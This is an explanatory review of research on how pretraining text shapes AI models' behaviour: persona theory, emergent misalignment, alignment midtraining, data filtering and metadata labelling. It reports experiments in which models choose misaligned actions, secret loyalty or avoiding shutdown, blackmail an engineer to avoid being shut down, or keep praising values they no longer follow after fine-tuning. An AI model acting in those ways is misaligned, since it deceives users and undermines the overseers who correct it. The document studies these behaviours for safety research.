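Web text also includes writing about AI, and some of the best-known AIs in fiction, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, try to kill people. Post-training teaches an assistant that it is an AI. If the assistant then behaves the way AIs are described in its corpus, those stories could make its behavior worse or better, depending on whether the AIs in them are frightening or admirable. Researchers have tested this by training models on corpora that differ only in their content about AI.

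### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain an assistant's character in two steps. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum argument requires some picture of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and the finished model mostly writes what the Assistant would say. Their account, published through Anthropic, builds on earlier work, including Andreas's description of language models as models of writers.

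On this view, every post-training example is evidence about the Assistant, so training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. A pretrained model similarly infers the source of a text, but that inference lasts only as long as the prompt. Post-training changes the parameters, so it affects every later conversation.

Some of the evidence comes from odd behaviour. In one test, researchers wrote the beginning of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with the words "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a goal that often appears in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, so the model probably took it from its pretraining corpus. Because the opening words already implied a secret goal, the answer is not evidence that the model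 had one.

### How does narrow training on bad behaviour spread?

The theory also explains a result from 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. Afterwards, the model also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although neither appeared in the training examples. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with human values or the developers' intentions. Training a model on wrong answers to medical questions can have a similar effect.

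Training on code with security flaws slipped into it makes the Assistant more malicious in general. According to Marks and colleagues, this happens because a person who slips such flaws into someone's code is more likely than average to be malicious. Training on the same code no longer has this effect if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, because a well-meaning programmer might also write it when asked. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as if it were the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states.

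Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in areas the training did not cover.

Researchers have also looked for the characters in models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o that became stronger when narrow training made the model misaligned. Strengthening the pattern directly made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so the narrow training seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned.

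*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such patterns appear early. Within the first 0.22% of pretraining, Olmo 3's internal activity already contained directions that correspond to character traits, and most of them could still steer the finished assistant. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that measures how closely a model is acting as its usual Assistant. Movement away from the Assistant along this direction predicts when the model will slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

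### How complete is the account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything an assistant does. At one extreme, the model could be a neutral simulator, and all the goals would belong to the Assistant. At the other, the model could have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might teach the model when to switch characters. If developers trained a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, for example, it could learn to simulate a character who lies or to switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the assistant would deceive users even though none of its characters was lying.

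One of their experiments is hard to explain as pure simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a dangerous one if it lands tails. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its pretrained version gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances in most such tests. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

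They are also unsure whether the theory will still hold as post-training increases. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions, can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network trained on no human text, as it did in programs that learned to play chess and Go. More of this training gives a model more chances to learn goals that belong to no character. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they did not notice the theory becoming less useful, but they describe this as an impression and give no measurements.

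Critics object first that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so if the model trained on it had stayed friendly, supporters could have said it was simulating a careless programmer. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the training examples look like.

Suppose a model initially assigns a 1.9% chance to the Assistant being careless and a 0.1% chance to it being malicious, and a competent, honest programmer would almost never write the code in the examples. If careless and malicious programmers are equally likely to write it, the chance of malice cannot rise above 5%, however many examples the model sees. If a malicious programmer would write it with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.5, ten independent examples raise the chance of malice to about 95%. Supporters of the theory say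 the examples did look malicious, because they contained flaws nobody had asked for. Critics answer that careless programmers make the same mistakes every day. The bird names are harder for critics to dismiss, but advance predictions would be better evidence than explanations of known results.

A second objection is that very capable systems will depend less on characters from their corpus. The exact wording of a prompt used to matter a great deal, but it matters less now that models have had more reinforcement learning. A comment on *The persona selection model* raises a related possibility from the forecast *AI 2027*, in which heavy training gradually distorts the Assistant's character instead of replacing it. Finally, *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses whether the Assistant is comparable to a simulated John F. Kennedy, since Kennedy existed outside the model and the Assistant may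 be only the model's idea of it.

### What happens when only the text about AI changes?

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then about 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had ordinary data. For the second, the team removed text about AI and hostile non-human intelligences, using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated some of the remaining documents to make up the volume. The other two had ordinary data plus machine-written documents about AIs facing difficult choices, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

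The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each described a situation and offered two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misaligned option always offered some advantage, such as more power or avoiding shutdown. The team asked each question in eight ways, with the options in both orders.

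For 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the team had also generated training documents about similar scenarios, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-training results are for a prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

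| Corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training | Textbook questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Before post-training, adding good examples worked much better than removing existing text about AI. Adding them worked almost as well on the textbook questions as on the article questions. Bad examples raised the rate by six points on the article questions but made no difference on the textbook ones.

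All four models then had the same post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model with good examples kept its advantage. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples now chose the misaligned action less often than the model with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns early to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

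That benefit disappeared when the bad examples came late. When the team added them only during midtraining, the model chose the misaligned action on 67% of article questions before post-training and 42% afterwards, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. Adding them in a short extra stage after midtraining had a similar effect. Good examples worked at any stage. When they appeared only in the extra stage, the finished model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, the same as when they had appeared throughout, although this used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

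### How far can the result be trusted?

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. It also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, which pulls its score towards 50% because the team averaged over both orders. Part of the gap between the models may therefore reflect how consistently they answered, not only which actions they favoured.

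The synthetic documents also closely matched the test. Even the textbook questions covered many of the same dangers, such as deception and seeking power, and the same AI model had written both sets of questions. Results on the textbook questions show that the effect extends to new questions, but not that it extends to unfamiliar kinds of situation. The team also tried less closely matched text, including classic novels rewritten to give characters such as Huckleberry Finn a kind AI companion, but these stories worked much less well. The added documents made little difference to scores on general personality tests and did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

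Other models did well on this test without a specially altered corpus. After their own post-training, the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action on 8% and 13% of article questions with the same prompt. They differ from the test models in many ways, so the comparison does not explain why they scored so well.

The models were also small, and the team trained each version only once and used no reinforcement learning in post-training. Adding good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points. The experiment is strong evidence that text about AI can change a model's answers to questions about AI, but much weaker evidence about how a modern assistant would behave in practice.

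### Did the effect hold up in larger models?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a replication on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The team trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good documents from the earlier study, another on the same amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, coding and related tasks, with no safety training.

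On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. In conversation tests, the good and bad documents usually had similar effects, and both left the model at least as well behaved as the untreated copy. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as trying to solve impossible coding problems without cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly.

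OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make a model more familiar with AI misbehaviour, so that it then learns good behaviour more efficiently. This could also explain why the model trained on bad examples did so well after post-training in the original study. If so, it would count against the simplest version of the persona theory, which predicts that stories about good and bad AIs have opposite effects. But OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining, and acknowledges that it may have added them too late or used too few.

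Anthropic had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a fictional scenario where an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

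These stories may have worked better than the rewritten novels because they described the AI's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions, though Kutasov and colleagues are not sure which features mattered. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This fits the persona theory, since post-training had shaped a character called Claude, and a different name may have led the model back to the way its corpus portrays AIs in general.

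Anthropic has applied these techniques to every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and reports large improvements. But it changed other parts of its safety training at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the documents.

Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. *Model spec midtraining* reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on how earlier documents explained the behaviour in the examples. Anthropic found that training on such documents before fine-tuning gave better results than fine-tuning alone at every scale tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

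### How easily does later training undo it?

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly documents fix a model's motives. They invented a shipping company whose AI clerks assign crews to voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples of the job in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

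The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still praised the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Documents about the charter were also a weak substitute for examples of its rules. When the team left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, the same model followed those clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. In a smaller model, the documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank further when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone apply them. Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once and used a simple, invented task, but real post-training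 data could easily contain a few examples that conflict with the intended character.

Training a character earlier may make it more durable. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, a fictional assistant responds in the first person to the text so far, guided by a written constitution. The team trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for one model and only at the end for another. Both models trained on the same words, so the difference between them comes from timing.

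The early comments made the model follow the constitution more closely and choose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. It outperformed the late version on these dilemmas by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in a smaller pair of models trained on less text. The late comments worked at least as well for resisting users who try to trick a model into giving harmful help. Tice and colleagues had found that late documents were nearly as good as early ones, but their documents described AIs from the outside and closely matched the test questions.

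Even the effect of the early comments depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues got the full benefit only when the post-training examples were written in the voice of the same fictional assistant. With ordinary answers to the same requests, much less of the fictional assistant's character carried over to the finished model.

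## Should developers remove unwanted text, keep it or label it?

Post-training can hide much of what a model learned from its corpus, but later training can often bring it back. Developers therefore have to decide before pretraining what to do about unwanted text. They can remove it, keep it and rely on post-training to control its effects, or keep it and label it. The best choice depends largely on whether they want to stop a model from knowing something or from behaving in a certain way.

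### How does a filter find unwanted text?

Removing unwanted text works well only if a model cannot easily infer what was removed, and if a filter can find the unwanted text without deleting much else. Many developers remove at least some material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information as material that was removed.

Most such filters use a classifier trained on examples of wanted and unwanted text, and the developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. When unwanted text is rare, even an accurate classifier deletes more harmless documents than unwanted ones. Suppose 2,000 documents in a million describe how to make a virus more dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will delete 1,900 dangerous documents and 9,980 harmless ones, and miss 100 dangerous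 ones. A lower threshold would catch more of those 100 but also delete more harmless documents.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reduced the work by filtering in two steps. They had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 biology papers, then searched the whole corpus for documents with at least two of these terms. About 92% of documents had fewer than two and needed no further check. A classifier then checked the rest and cleared the harmless ones, using less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

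### Does removed knowledge stay out?

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on harmless biology that is closely related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document that a word search flagged, without a classifier checking them first. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. For midtraining, adding the classifier reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

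The filtered models scored close to chance when judging each answer separately, and the team saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the removed material, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Earlier post-training defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

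Removing text from the training data does not stop a model from using a document placed in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone, but no defence worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology to the training data, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

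Filters that delete whole documents lose harmless text and can miss dangerous sentences in otherwise ordinary articles. Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They chose medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their classifier read the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can mean an illness or a computer program. They replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict them.

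In the largest model, token filtering was far more effective than deleting documents. An unfiltered model could have reached the token-filtered model's loss on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as models grew. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, but no worse on other subjects. Filtering did not stop models from writing about medicine, and one filtered model wrote incorrectly that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

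A developer would want such a model to decline medical questions. After training on examples of refusals, the model with tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and its refusals of ordinary requests did not rise notably. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Why is bad behaviour harder to filter out?

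The results for harmful behaviour are less encouraging. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) filtered out harmful text more generally from its models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and that a series of examples in the prompt could still make them misbehave. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text made models worse at recognising it.

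O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the model has to learn. A laboratory method consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning it. A model needs no such facts to be rude or willing to help a criminal. It can, for example, assemble an insult from words it learned in harmless sentences.

Rathi and Radford explain their refusal results in a similar way. A model that has never learned medicine can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, but a toxic remark may contain only familiar ones. Their filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed several subjects might therefore get a model that refuses questions about all of them but cannot apply a different rule to each.

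*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that filtering unsafe images out of the training data did not noticeably reduce the quality of image models' pictures. But the models still produced some unsafe images, even when trained without any image that an automated judge had flagged. Fine-tuning on images that all the judges had rated safe then raised the rate of unsafe output in every model. The rate rose by 8.7 percentage points in one model that had been trained without unsafe images.

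*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports better results in ordinary use when safety measures begin at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. For text about AI itself, Tice and colleagues found that adding stories of well-behaved AIs helped more than filtering alone.

### Removing Russian state propaganda

Political text raises a different problem, because developers must decide which views are unwanted. When Bergmanis and colleagues built TildeOpen, their model for European languages, they removed websites on public and custom blocklists, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions. They described complying with the sanctions as a legal obligation.

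The team still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian text in the remaining Russian data, so they added a filter that the law did not require. A program sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by which words tended to occur together. The team then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

The team mainly argues that Russian law suppresses one side of these debates. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has carried a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and a law of December 2022 restricts what people may publish about LGBT rights. Russian web text on these subjects is therefore a poor sample of what Russian speakers think. The team did not apply the topic filter to other languages because people writing in those languages can publish a wider range of views.

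This is a reasonable argument against treating the raw text as public opinion, but the filter removes text by subject, whatever its viewpoint, so it would delete an exile's criticism of the war along with an official defence of it. A model trained on the rest would have to rely more on text in other languages to answer questions in Russian about the war, and facts often transfer poorly between languages. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances, including discussions in forums. They did not test for political bias or train a matching model without the filter, so its effect on TildeOpen's answers is unknown.

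### Can toxic text make a model easier to control?

The case for keeping unwanted text rests on the assumptions that a model needs examples of bad behaviour to recognise it and that developers can suppress the behaviour later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, to about 20 billion tokens of C4. The forum's share of the data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained a one-billion-parameter model twice on each mixture.

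Their idea depends on how networks store concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. When a network has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and changing one concept also disturbs others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over every other concept j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a tiny network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept with few training examples was more entangled than the rest. Its entanglement fell towards their average, about 0.8, as the team added examples.

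The larger models showed a similar pattern. Probes detected toxicity slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% forum text than in the one trained without it, and they were especially accurate in more parts of the network.

The team then tried several ways to reduce toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% forum text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 using prompts from a test called ToxiGen. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a rise means the correction has made the model worse at predicting text in general.

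| Correction | Toxicity, clean corpus | Loss, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% forum text | Loss, 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

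The forum text made the model more toxic without correction, but less toxic with any of these corrections. Steering worked best at a dose of 10%. Larger doses worked less well, but still left the steered model less toxic than the steered clean one. Training on preferred answers worked best at a dose of 15%. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples of good answers gained less than two points at any dose.

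The strongest steering also damaged the forum-trained model more than the clean one, so comparing the two at that strength exaggerates the benefit. Medium steering of the forum-trained model and strong steering of the clean one caused similar damage (losses of 2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the forum-trained model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on a second test (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, it did better on both tests at almost the same loss.

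Li and colleagues tested this approach only on toxicity, apart from one small trial of adversarial prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other model. This difference of 15 prompts out of 200 could be chance. They leave other traits, such as dishonesty, to future work. The closest result for another trait comes from Tice and colleagues, who found that stories of badly behaved AIs early in training left a model better behaved after post-training.

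### How does labelling work?

Labelling assumes that unwanted text does harm mainly when a model confuses it with other text. In metadata conditioning, developers place a label before each document, usually the address of its website. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used the following steps:

1. They placed a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document.
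2. They trained the model to predict the document but not the label, which served only as context.
3. After 90% of pretraining, they removed the labels and trained on plain documents for the remaining 10%.

The last step trains the model on unlabelled text so that it can work without labels. A model trained with labels to the end averaged 50.3% on ten tests given without labels, compared with 55.7% for a model that never had labels. A model trained with labels and then the final unlabelled stage averaged 56.7%.

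In the latent-source formula, the model has to infer the source from the text when there is no label, but with a label for source s it can use p(next | text, s) directly. In the Moon-landing example, a suspicious opening line raised the probability of "faked" to 64%. If the model treated an encyclopedia label as certain, the probability would stay at 1%, whatever the opening line.

Labelling also lets developers steer the finished model. On one common-sense test, Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's. Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely. Even invented addresses could help, presumably because they contained familiar words such as "fact" and "quiz".

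Users can type an address too, or imitate the style of a bad source. *Steerable by Design* (2026) therefore feeds the label to the model through a separate channel that the text cannot overwrite. This protects a model on the developer's own servers better than one that anyone can download and alter.

### Why do labels speed up learning?

Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on labelled text. Its average test score matched that of a model trained on 50% more text without labels. They tried other labels to find out why.

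| Label | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Website address | 56.7% |
| Full page address | 56.8% |
| Random string for each website | 56.7% |
| Topic written by a language model | 56.6% |
| Address only for the most common 0.2% of sites | 56.4% |
| Only the ending of the address, such as "org" | 56.2% |

A random string worked as well as the real address, even though it shows only which documents come from the same website. The benefit therefore seems to come from grouping documents. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favour useful groups or may organise its knowledge better, but they do not know which. They trained each version only once, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

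*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) partly confirmed this. A model trained on 60 billion tokens with full page addresses had the same average test score as one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. The researchers left the addresses off a random tenth of the text throughout training instead of removing them all at the end. The benefit appeared when the prompt included five worked examples, but almost disappeared without examples. The team could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' own schedule, possibly because it used different data, models and test software.

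In that experiment, labels for educational quality, or for topic and format, did not speed up learning. They could still guide what a model wrote. To strengthen a label's effect, Fan and colleagues multiplied each word's unlabelled probability by

(probability with the label / probability without it)^γ,

then rescaled the results. If a label raises a word's probability from 2% to 8%, the ratio is 4. With γ at 1.5, the word's weight becomes 2% × 8 = 16% before rescaling.

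*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up published in November, showed that quality labels had failed because they were too coarse. The original scores had been rounded to 3, 4 or 5. When the team used a scale from 25 to 50, training on 60 billion labelled tokens again matched training on 100 billion unlabelled ones. With more specific topic labels, it took 80 billion tokens to match the same result. Combining web addresses with the finer quality scores sped up early learning but left the final model no better than one trained without labels.

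The team concludes that labels need to be fine-grained, but the number of groups cannot fully explain which labels helped. The finer quality scale helped with only 26 values, while the topic and format labels did not help despite having 576 combinations. Labels placed after each document, for the model to predict, also helped in some cases, but less.

Labelling has since been used outside small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an openly released model whose training documents began with labels for their type, language, subject area and source. *MAPLE* (2026) sets up a comparison of models trained on news with and without labels for the country of publication, which is seldom clear from ordinary web text.

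### Can labels mark harmful text?

Developers can also label documents by quality or harm. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues trained models on text tagged as good or bad, so that a developer could later ask for the good kind. *Safety Pretraining* inserts copies of a warning token at random points in unsafe passages, adding 5% to their length, and never in safe ones. While the model writes, a search procedure steers it away from continuations likely to lead to the warning token. The model thus learns from the unsafe text and also learns a signal that can be used to avoid producing more of it.

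Li and colleagues compared their approach with two earlier labelling methods. A model whose training text stated whether each post was toxic scored 19.0 on ToxiGen and 30.1 on the second test, where lower scores are better on both. One trained with numerical toxicity scores reached 22.0 and 28.3. With weak steering, the model trained on 10% forum text did better than either, scoring 16.3 and 20.1, and it had a lower loss on ordinary text. This is evidence for keeping toxic text, but the comparison covers only one trait in one small model, and it compares labels alone with forum text plus steering.

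### Which policy suits which aim?

Suppose the million-page corpus contains not only the 2,000 pages on dangerous viruses but also 50,000 abusive posts and 20,000 government-scripted articles about a war. Independent authors have written only 500 articles about that war in the same language. No study has compared all three policies on such a corpus, so the table shows the results we would expect from the experiments.

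| Unwanted text | Remove it | Keep it | Label it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous virus research | The model knows little about it and is hard to retrain | The model learns it, and attackers can undo the safeguards | The model learns it, and the label might help someone retrieve it |
| Abusive posts | The model is less abusive at first but recognises abuse less well | The model is more abusive at first but easier to correct | The developer can ask for text of the other kind |
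| Scripted war articles | A topic filter also deletes the 500 independent articles | Official articles supply 98% of the coverage | The model can separate the two versions if the labels are right |

The evidence best supports removing text that contains dangerous knowledge, especially if the developer plans to release the model for anyone to download and alter. The 100 pages that the filter missed would still matter, and the harmless pages it deleted would mostly come from related subjects such as ordinary virology. Keeping a moderate amount of toxic text may help, but only if the developer corrects the model in post-training. A developer who plans to release the pretrained model without post-training has more reason to filter toxic text out.

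Labelling disputed or one-sided text preserves what each side wrote, but it depends on knowing the source. Most of the official wording in the Chinese corpus came from sites with no known link to the government or the news, so labels based on website addresses would miss it. A classifier could label the text by its wording instead, but its mistakes would become part of the training data. Filters can also delete some groups' writing more than others', whereas a mistaken label at least leaves the text in the corpus.

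Developers can use different policies for different text, and removing text from training data doesn't have to deny everyone the knowledge in it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive biology out of a model's training data and giving trusted users a version that can look it up in a separate database. The model can use documents placed in its prompt, which is a weakness when an attacker supplies them, but here it would let a vaccine researcher get answers that the model alone could not give.
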